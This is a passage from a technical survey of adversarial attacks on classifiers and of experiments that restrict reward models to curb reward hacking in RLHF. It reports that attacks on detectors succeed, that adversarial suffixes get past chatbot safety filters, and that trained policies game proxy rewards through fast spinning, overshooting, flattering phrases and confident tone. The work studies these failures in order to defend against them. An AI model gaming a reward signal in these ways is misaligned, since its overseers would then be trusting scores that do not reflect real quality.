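To find out what the successful attacks were exploiting, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points and checked whether each attack also changed those networks' predictions. An attack that did had probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned, while one that didn't had exploited a quirk of one network. When changes of up to 8 fooled the network trained on "robust" images, fewer than 10 per cent of the successful attacks left the other networks' predictions nearly unchanged. Fragile features had come back, even though the researchers had built the training images to exclude them.

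Deleting a word from a spam filter's list stops the filter from using that word. Editing training images doesn't have the same effect, because the network learns how to combine the pixels and can build new fragile features from what is left.

A network's individual quirks matter more when attacks are weak. When changes were limited to 3, about 40 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the other networks, but this share fell to almost zero when the limit was 8. At the lower limit, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small shifts in its own weights, reduced the share to 16 per cent. It did not make the fragile features harder to manipulate, as the average change needed was 1.3 per cent of the pixel range with or without it, compared with 5.1 per cent after adversarial training.

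### Dropping directions and shades

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, used principal component analysis to remove some of the information that attackers exploit. The method describes each image by its position along a set of directions, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The designer keeps only the directions with the most variation and trains the classifier on those.

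Removing directions along which images vary little might make a classifier harder to fool. Suppose images typically differ by 10 units along one direction and by 0.1 along another. For both to influence the classifier's score equally, the second needs a weight 100 times as large. An attacker who shifts an image by 0.1 units along the second direction then changes the score 100 times as much as with the same shift along the first. Removing the second direction takes some information away from the classifier, but it also prevents the attacker from using the direction where small shifts change the score most.

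The researchers tested this defence on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, where 331 directions capture 99 per cent of the variation, and on smartphone measurements of people walking, sitting or standing. Even an attacker who knew about the defence needed up to five times as large a change to fool the classifier as without it. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually fell by 0.5 to 2 per cent. The researchers also proposed a milder version that shrinks the low-variation directions instead of removing them, so a classifier can still use them, but only with larger weights.

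Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still succeed if the changes are large enough. The result is modest, but they did test the defence against someone trying to get around it.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduce the detail in an image. One method stores each colour with fewer shades, and another smooths the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If only black and white are available, a dark grey pixel at 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) becomes black, even after an attacker raises it to 0.4. On handwritten digits, rounding to black and white lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 99.43 to 99.33 per cent and raised accuracy against one strong attack from 0 to 100 per cent.

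Colour photographs need more shades. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the attack tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

| Shades per colour | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (original) | 94.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 94.6% | 40% |
| 16 | 93.1% | 84% |

Reducing the number of shades in an image doesn't help when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels, because changes that large remain after rounding. Smoothing the image raised accuracy against such attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0 to over 75 per cent, but it also blurred useful detail and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 89.3 per cent.

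Xu and colleagues therefore mainly use squeezing to detect attacks. They run the network on both the original image and its squeezed versions, and flag the image if the predictions differ too much. The network should still label an ordinary picture of a cat "cat" after squeezing, but if the picture has been altered to make the network label it "dog", squeezing may change the label back to "cat". With the threshold set to flag about 5 per cent of ordinary images, the detector caught 98 per cent of successful attacks on digits and about 85 per cent on two sets of photographs. Detection rates varied widely by attack, and on CIFAR-10 the detector caught every example from some attacks but only 21 per cent from one of the simplest.

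### Attackers who know about the defence

Those tests used attacks that were not designed to counter squeezing. Rounding removes a change to a pixel only if the pixel's value stays on the same side of a cut-off, so an attacker who knows the cut-offs can choose changes that cross them. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks easily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

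In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection schemes from seven papers, including some based on principal components and some on blurring. Many missed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and all ten failed against attacks designed for each one. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the features thought to reveal an altered image were mostly specific to the attacks researchers had tried.

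This makes it hard to judge a promising method from *Less is More* (Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues, 2021). The method masks part of the network's last internal layer before the decision, rather than masking the image. For each image, it aims to ignore the values in that layer that change most when the image changes slightly.

The first test used an idealised version that could compare the altered image with the original. Masking the 50 least stable values raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 47.3 per cent, with adversarial training alone, to 81.6 per cent, close to its 83.2 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. A real system doesn't have the original, so the practical version searches near the image it receives for one that produces weaker internal signals and uses that for comparison.

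| Defence | Attacked images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| With masking, original image known | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| With masking, original image unknown | 63.4% | 82.2% |

The improvement was smaller on a version of the task with 100 classes, where accuracy under attack rose from 23.9 to 28.6 per cent.

Even when the original image was known, masking helped only if the network had been trained with it. Adding the mask only after training lowered accuracy under attack from 47.3 to 39.3 per cent, presumably because the network relied on the values that the mask removed. Training with the mask and then leaving it off gave an accuracy of 44.7 per cent. A designer who wants to cut features inside a network therefore probably has to retrain it.

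Ozfatura and colleagues tested the practical version with a standard attack and found that doubling the number of steps made almost no difference. But this doesn't show how well the defence would resist an attack that took the mask into account. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point to earlier work by Anish Athalye and others, who defeated several defences that only made it harder for an attacker to calculate which way to alter an image. The gain from 47.3 to 63.4 per cent may likewise shrink under an attack designed with the mask in mind.

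### A guarantee from random masking

Some defences come with a proof that covers every attack of a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, get one by hiding most of the image at random:

1. Keep $k$ of the image's $d$ pixels, chosen at random, and mark the rest as missing.
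2. Classify what is left, using a network trained on images masked in the same way.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new random choices, and give the answer that gets the most votes.

Suppose an attacker alters $\rho$ pixels. If the kept pixels include none of these, the network sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its vote can't change. The attacker can therefore affect only those rounds in which the kept set includes at least one altered pixel. The share of such rounds is

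$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \bigg/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

With 45 of 784 pixels kept and 8 altered, $\Delta$ is about 0.38. If "7" would win 90 per cent of the votes without an attack, the attacker can bring its share no lower than 52 per cent, so "7" still wins. At 85 per cent, its share could fall to 47 per cent, and the guarantee no longer holds. An image therefore needs about 88 per cent agreement for a guarantee against 8 altered pixels. With 12 altered pixels, there is no guarantee even if the vote is unanimous, because more than half of the votes could change.

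The method can only estimate vote shares from a sample, so Levine and Feizi's guarantees hold with 95 per cent confidence. The last column of the table shows how many altered pixels the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images.

| Pixels kept, of 784 | Accuracy | Altered pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | no guarantee |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

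Keeping fewer pixels makes the network less likely to receive an altered one, but also less confident in its answer. The best guarantee comes from keeping 40 or 45 pixels. In practice the classifier did better than its guarantee. One attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels to succeed, versus 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence in the comparison.

Accuracy falls more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the largest guarantee covered 7 altered pixels, with accuracy of at most 78.3 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent for the unprotected network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, keeping 1,000 of about 50,000 pixels gave a guarantee against 16 altered pixels and lowered accuracy from about 76 to 61 per cent.

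Random masking keeps the redundancy that ordinary feature selection removes, because every pixel can still contribute and no small group determines the result. If the classifier instead always used the same 45 best pixels and discarded the others, an attacker would know which pixels to change. Telling the network which pixels are missing also helps. A rival method that replaced them with random colours could guarantee safety against only 4 altered pixels on digits and one on ImageNet.

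The guarantee depends only on the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. An attacker who makes a tiny change to every pixel affects every random set, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the guarantee provides no protection. Random masking therefore protects better against a sticker on a road sign than against a faint pattern across the whole image.

In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a related method for text, *erase-and-check*, which protects a filter that screens requests to a chatbot. Attackers sometimes add a string of meaningless text to a harmful request to get it past such a filter. Erase-and-check tests the full message and shortened versions of it, made by removing tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time from the end, and blocks the message if the filter flags any version. If the filter would catch the harmful request on its own, erase-and-check will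 also catch it with extra text at the end, up to the number of tokens removed, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The drawback is that a harmless message has more chances to set off the filter.

Developers also shorten prompts to reduce computing costs, often by using a small model to choose which words to keep. This gives no comparable guarantee, because the shortened prompt may omit words that a filter needs, and an attacker may be able to influence which words are kept.

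### Fragments and shortcuts

Removing parts of an input can also reveal what a model relies on. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues described *input reduction*, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to a model's confidence, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They applied it to models that answered questions about passages and images, and to models that judged whether one sentence followed from another.

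Often only a word or two of the input remained. One passage described how the inventor Nikola Tesla spent an investment from John Jacob Astor. When the researchers reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse with such fragments than with the full questions. In this example, the model still had the whole passage, so it was probably picking out a phrase that looked like an answer without using much of the question.

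Input reduction is better for finding possible shortcuts than for confirming them. A model that has never seen a one-word question may be overconfident about it for reasons that don't affect its answers to full questions. Some fragments also contain more information than they seem to. Levine and Feizi's network could often recognise a digit from 45 scattered pixels because the rest of the image was largely redundant. To confirm a shortcut, researchers need to change the suspected cue in a complete input and see whether the prediction changes with it.

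Feng and colleagues also tried to fix this by training the models further to be uncertain about the fragments. Accuracy on full inputs stayed about the same, and input reduction then stopped at longer fragments that made more sense to people.

Removing one known shortcut may lead a model to use another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) by creating images in which a network had to tell city cars from country cars. Most of the city cars had a city background and a typical city object next to them, and most of the country cars had rural ones, so the network could do well without using the car itself. Methods that reduced its reliance on one of these cues often increased its reliance on the other.

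Suppose the background and the object in an image each match the car 95 per cent of the time. A network that can't use the background can still get 95 per cent right from the object alone, so training does little to make it learn what the cars look like. Some reward models also replace one shortcut with another. A designer who tests only the removed cue would count the change as a success, so a useful test must also vary the other cues.

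## Experiments on restricting what a reward model can use

An image classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes when the background changes. If a reward model relies on a similarly irrelevant feature, training pushes the policy to produce more of that feature, often far more than appears in the reward model's training data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by hiding some inputs from the reward model or by restricting its internal representation to information relevant to quality.

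### Hiding features from a robot's reward model

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) hid inputs from reward models in experiments with simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could generate preferences automatically. They recorded a skilled policy with varying amounts of random movement mixed in, compared 52,326 pairs of recordings, and marked the recording with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. They trained a small neural network on these preferences as the reward model, then trained a new policy to maximise its score.

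| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the policy training.

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The reward model also received eight distractors, numbers that have no effect on the true reward: the target's coordinates, the joints' speeds, and the sines and cosines of their angles. In the training data, higher speed happened to correlate with slightly higher reward. A small positive weight on speed barely reduced the reward model's test accuracy, but the policy trained on it earned a high score by spinning the arm very fast. Removing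 all eight distractors greatly improved the policy, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number left in.

Removing distractors didn't help in the Feeding task, because the misleading correlation involved a feature the reward model needed, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Suppose the mouth is at 0 and the spoon starts at −30 centimetres. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so its position increased as it got closer to 0. The reward model learned to reward something like the increase rather than the closeness, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

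Hiding relevant features did much more damage. When the reward model in Feeding had no information about what happened to the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. When the reward model had all the relevant features, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. (This is well above the 60 per cent in the table, so other settings evidently differed.) The policy itself didn't need the information about the food, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without it.

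In Itch Scratching, neither removing distractors nor adding data produced a successful policy. Adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion did help. The reward model's existing inputs already contained the information needed to compute this feature, but the model hadn't learned to combine them.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far each policy had moved from the data used to train its reward model. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in that data from those the policy produced, then averaged its log-odds over each set to estimate the KL divergence in each direction. Removing distractors lowered the sum of the two divergences from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. The Itch Scratching policy still failed despite the smaller shift. Penalising the shift during training made performance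 worse, because the penalty gave the policy something else to exploit.

Using a smaller network is another way to restrict what a reward model can learn. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the training data, but worse on the states the policy reached. The effect of network size on the policies varied with the task and the amount of data.

### Measuring over-optimisation

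Gao, Schulman and Hilton identified over-optimisation by a falling score from the "gold" reward model. More recent experiments often use other measures. In mathematics, researchers can count correct final answers. For open-ended chat, they can have a strong language model compare the policy's answers with the starting model's at intervals during training. If the policy's win rate rises and then drops, training has gone too far. Because such a judge may make the same errors as the reward model, a steady win rate is weaker evidence against over-optimisation than a steady rate of correct answers.

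A reward model with higher test accuracy does not always produce a better policy. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.

### Charging for information

The *information bottleneck* limits how much a reward model's internal representation can retain about an answer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend a version they first presented in 2024, called InfoRM. Its objective is to maximise

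$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the pair of answers, $Y$ is which one people preferred, and $S$ is the representation. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term favours information about the preference, and the second penalises everything else. These quantities are hard to calculate directly, so training uses an approximation:

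1. A language model reads the prompt and an answer, and produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in the representation.
2. The method draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. A small network turns the numbers into a score, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.
4. Training also adds a charge of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between each distribution and a standard normal one.

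A number with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every answer is pure noise and has no penalty. A number with a mean $\mu$ of 2 and a spread $\sigma$ of 0.5 carries some information about the answer, but has a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, or about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that adds 0.23 to the loss. The reward model therefore keeps information only if it improves predictions of people's preferences enough to offset the penalty.

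The preference data therefore determine which information counts as irrelevant. The bottleneck should remove accidental patterns, but if people in the data tend to prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training favors keeping it. The bottleneck may also discard something the designer cares about, such as a short warning in medical advice, because representing the warning takes up capacity wherever it appears, even if it rarely affects which answer people choose.

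Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on comparisons of how helpful and harmless answers were, then trained policies on an equal mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. GPT-4 judged the results. Policies trained with the bottleneck beat those trained with a plain reward model on all four language models. They also beat policies trained with ensembles, which combine several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest.

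A policy trained with a plain reward model and the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model was harder to beat. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the bottleneck policy won and lost against it; the rest were ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | Safety prompts | Safety prompts, with outlier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 to 9.9 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
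| Mistral 7B | 70.5 to 9.1 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 to 14.7 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 to 12.1 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

For two of the four language models, the bottleneck alone did slightly worse on safety prompts than the plain reward model with a KL penalty. Its win rate on these prompts also declined late in training, so some reward hacking remained.

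Miao and colleagues then added a penalty for unusual answers. They noticed that hacked answers had unusual representations compared with the starting model's answers. If those ordinary answers have an average representation $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the policy's reward for an answer with representation $s$ becomes

$$r - \gamma\sqrt{(s - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - m)}.$$

The square root is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far $s$ is from the average relative to the usual variation in each direction. With this penalty, the policy won more often than it lost on safety prompts for all four language models. The improvement came from restricting both the policy and the reward model.

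GPT-4 also classified answers as hacked or not, using a list of signs that included excessive caution, missing the point and repetition. A refusal could therefore count as reward hacking if GPT-4 classified it as too cautious. A developer who wanted a more cautious chatbot might have counted some of the same answers as successes.

### Separating what the reward can use

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer correct mathematics solutions over incorrect ones, then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against each. The bottleneck failed badly, and their own reward model, CausalRM, did best.

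| Reward model | Accuracy at picking the better solution | Policy's correct answers | Policy's correct answers, other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Plain | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| Bottleneck | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The bottleneck reward model was less than 2 points worse than the plain one at picking the better solution, but the policy trained with it was about 20 points less accurate. That policy often stopped early or left out the final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high. The bottleneck may have discarded the information needed to notice an unfinished solution. Tuning may also have contributed, because Yang and colleagues used the recommended penalty of 0.1 for the bottleneck but only 0.001 for the similar penalty in their own model.

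CausalRM divides the representation into a part $z^c$, which the reward can use, and a part $z^{nc}$, which it can't. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 K_{nc} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss, calculated from $z^c$ alone, and $K_c$ and $K_{nc}$ are information penalties like the bottleneck's. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is a decoder's error in rebuilding the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from throwing information away. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of a predictor that guesses people's preferences from $z^{nc}$. The predictor learns to reduce this error while the rest of the model learns to increase it, which should move information that predicts preferences into $z^c$.

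This guards against leaving out features that people's choices depend on, but it doesn't identify which of those features are spurious. If people prefer longer answers, the objective favors moving length into $z^c$, where it can influence the reward.

Yang and colleagues' test results were more favourable than this suggests. When they grouped correct mathematical solutions by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.14 for the bottleneck. They also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the chat training data. On test data where the phrase no longer indicated the better answer, the plain model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after normal training. The drop was 4.0 points for the bottleneck and 1.7 for CausalRM. It isn't clear from the objective why CausalRM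 relied so little on a phrase that predicted the label. The information penalties seem to have been essential, because without them accuracy fell to 46 per cent, below chance.

In their chat experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B policies for one pass through the data and used a larger Qwen model to judge between them. On safety prompts, the policy trained with CausalRM won 55.9 per cent of comparisons with the plain reward model's policy and lost 13.2 per cent. It won 38.5 per cent of comparisons with the bottleneck reward model's policy and lost 24.3 per cent. The main comparison didn't include an ensemble.

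### A score with fewer active parts

An ordinary reward model multiplies each number in its final representation by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this with a sum of 1,024 factors:

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0.$$

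$\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in an answer, and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. The model represents both as probability distributions. Training minimises the preference loss plus a small penalty for moving these distributions away from priors concentrated near zero. Only a few factors should then be active in any answer, and many should have almost no weight. For example, a factor for tidy formatting can be active in an answer but have almost no effect on the score.

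Duan and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, starting from Google's Gemma 2B. The table gives their accuracy at picking the better answer.

| Reward model | Ordinary comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.8% | 59.9% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 58.8% |
| Bottleneck | 71.6% | 79.5% |
| Sparse, non-negative | 74.2% | 80.9% |

Both restricted models were far better than the ensemble on safety comparisons, so the restrictions didn't remove the information that these comparisons require. The advantage mostly disappeared with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was already very accurate. The method raised that model's overall accuracy from 93.1 to 93.6 per cent, while its safety accuracy went from 92.7 to 92.6 per cent.

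Scores also depended less on length. On a test whose wrong answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In another test, the researchers generated many answers and kept the one their reward model scored highest. As they chose from more answers, the plain model's choices got worse according to a gold reward model, while the sparse model's scores continued to agree with the gold model.

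The evidence from policy training is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 on 20,000 prompts and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They report that the average score rose from 62.8 to 75.0 per cent for one version and from 55.7 to 62.3 per cent for the other. But the individual benchmark scores before training average 67.5 and 62.1 per cent, so the real gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33 to 72 per cent. Training on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it probably changed how the model presented its answers. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, and on average preferred the trained model's answer in 51 per cent of pairs and the original's in 31 per cent. This comparison shows an improvement over the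 original model, but doesn't test whether training with a plain reward model would have done as well.

The rule against negative values may make it harder to penalize unsafe answers. Gimenez and colleagues' monotonic malware detectors used a similar rule so that attackers couldn't lower a file's suspicion score by adding harmless material. With a reward model, though, adding harmful material to an answer should lower its score. Because no factor can subtract points, a dangerous passage can lower the score only by making other factors less active.

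Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe what the most important factors represented. It linked some to refusing unsafe requests, and similar factors appeared when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, a different model and different data. But in one of these runs, factor 823 appears under both "safety refusal" and "unsafe direct compliance". The factor may respond more to the subject of a request than to whether the answer is safe. Deleting it to stop the model from rewarding unsafe answers could also remove some of the model's reward for refusing.

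### When a person names what is irrelevant

With the bottleneck, CausalRM and the sparse model, the designer doesn't need to list the spurious features. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead ask the designer to name a property $Z$ that shouldn't affect the reward. Their goal is *counterfactual invariance*, which means that an answer's score would stay the same if $Z$ changed and everything unrelated to $Z$ did not. Researchers seldom have two versions of an answer that differ only in this way, so the method enforces a weaker condition, that scores are statistically independent of $Z$. It sorts answers into groups by $Z$ and minimises

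$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ.

If answers in one group are better on average, making the distributions equal pushes the model to ignore that real difference in quality. A second version, which Wang and colleagues call *conditional*, therefore compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones.

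Wang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and training data in which "Yes, you are right." opened 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. After policy training, they generated 50 answers to each test prompt. With a plain reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 93 per cent of prompts. The basic method reduced this to 63 per cent and the conditional version to 20 per cent. They describe this as a reduction in sycophancy, but the user in these prompts had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The result shows that the method can suppress a named phrase, but not that the policy became more willing to correct a user who was wrong.

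Other tests show that the restriction can reduce accuracy. The researchers altered collections of reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic, such as food, and then trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the conditional version nearly eliminated the bias towards the topic and raised average accuracy on reviews that mentioned it from 70 to 99 per cent. On IMDB film reviews, it cut the average bias by about two thirds, but accuracy fell from 74 to 58 per cent. On the same reviews, the basic version cut the bias by only about a third but raised accuracy to 88 per cent. The conditional version evidently discarded information that the film classifier needed.

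Deciding which properties are irrelevant can also be a moral or medical judgement. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to ignore demographic details, then tested a policy trained with it on decisions such as whether to prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant. A measure of how much age, race and gender affected the decisions fell from 0.121 with a plain reward model to 0.058. Most people would want race to have no effect, but doctors may consider age relevant to how much a patient would benefit. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that "true" causality refers to what the user believes is true.

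A designer may not know in advance what to name. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, search for harmful features inside a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. In one of their examples, a step in a mathematical solution required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, but the reward model gave it 0.973. To find features behind such errors, they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. If $h$ is the original list of $d$ numbers, $z$ is the new one and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from $z$, the autoencoder minimises

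$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second, like the lasso's penalty, keeps most of $z$ at zero. Each entry then often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a type of calculation or a stock phrase.

People label a sample of steps as normal or hacked, meaning wrong but highly scored. A statistical test picks out the features whose activity differs most between the two groups. For each new step, the method estimates the score with one of these features switched on and with it switched off, then averages the two. Suppose a wrong step containing a persuasive phrase scores 0.97 with the feature on and 0.31 with it off, which gives an adjusted score of 0.64. A correct step without the phrase scores 0.75 with the feature off and would score 0.95 with it on, so its adjusted score is 0.85 and it now ranks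 above the wrong step.

Song and colleagues' method adjusts a reward model without retraining it. In Ozfatura and colleagues' experiments on images, masking part of a network without retraining made it easier to fool, but Song and colleagues chose which features to alter based on their link to errors. On two sets of mathematics problems, their adjustment reduced reward hacking and led to more correct answers, while altering random features made little difference. The optimisation was relatively mild, since a search procedure used the scores to choose among solutions from a model that wasn't being trained. Training a policy on the adjusted scores could lead it to exploit features that the labelled examples didn't reveal.

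The method also depends on people agreeing about which high scores are mistakes. They can usually agree about a step in a mathematical proof, but agreeing about a chatbot's refusals is harder. A feature that is active in excessive refusals may also be active in sensible ones.

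## Experiments on removing one bias from a reward model

Few people would defend a reward model that prefers a wrong answer because the right one is longer. A designer who finds a bias like this can try to remove it without changing the rest of the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do this without retraining the reward model. They find a direction in its internal representation that tracks the bias and delete it, a technique called *null-space projection*. This worked for some biases but not others. Even when a fix removes the intended bias, a policy trained on the corrected score can drift towards another, much as an image classifier that loses one shortcut may rely more on another.

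### Finding a direction and deleting it

To find the direction for length, the researchers give the reward model pairs of correct answers to the same question, one long and one short. For each answer they record $h$, the model's last internal representation before the score. They average these representations separately for the long and the short answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

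$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}$$

They then project this direction out of each new answer's representation, with $\alpha$ setting how much of it to remove:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 removes it completely. To remove several directions, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another and then subtract each in turn.

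If the score is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the edit lowers it by $\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Suppose $w \cdot p$ is 0.4, and $p \cdot h$ is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The verbose answer then gains 0.8 points over the concise one from this direction, and the projection removes that advantage. If $w \cdot p$ is −0.4, the verbose answer loses 0.8 points and the projection restores them. The same edit can correct a model that scores long answers too high or one that scores them too low, whereas a fixed penalty on length would make the second model worse.

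Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork family and were built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The other two were AllenAI's model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. At the time of the study, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

### Reward models that punish long answers

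The length test used grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The researchers had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then rewrote the correct solutions at much greater length, averaging 477 words, without changing the answers. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the longer version. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution.

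| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after projection | Verbose, before | Verbose, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the common bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance on concise solutions, so its score of 83.7 per cent on verbose ones came from favouring length. Projection removed the bias but couldn't give the model the ability to judge mathematics.

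The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to stop them from favoring long answers, and apparently overcorrected. AllenAI's model scored an incorrect solution higher than a verbose correct one 44 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when the correct solution was concise. Projection closed most of that gap, in effect undoing part of the earlier fix. For Skywork's Llama model, the improvement was not statistically significant.

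### Hedging, confidence and position

To test for a bias against uncertainty, the researchers began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding this phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy at preferring them to incorrect ones by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right. After projection, the average penalty for hedging was close to zero.

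Projection also made the remaining preference for direct answers depend more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Skywork's larger Qwen model originally scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one almost every time, even on questions it got wrong. After projection, it scored the direct version higher 70 per cent of the time on questions it got right and 50 per cent on those it got wrong. The deleted direction had apparently been obscuring useful information about the model's uncertainty.

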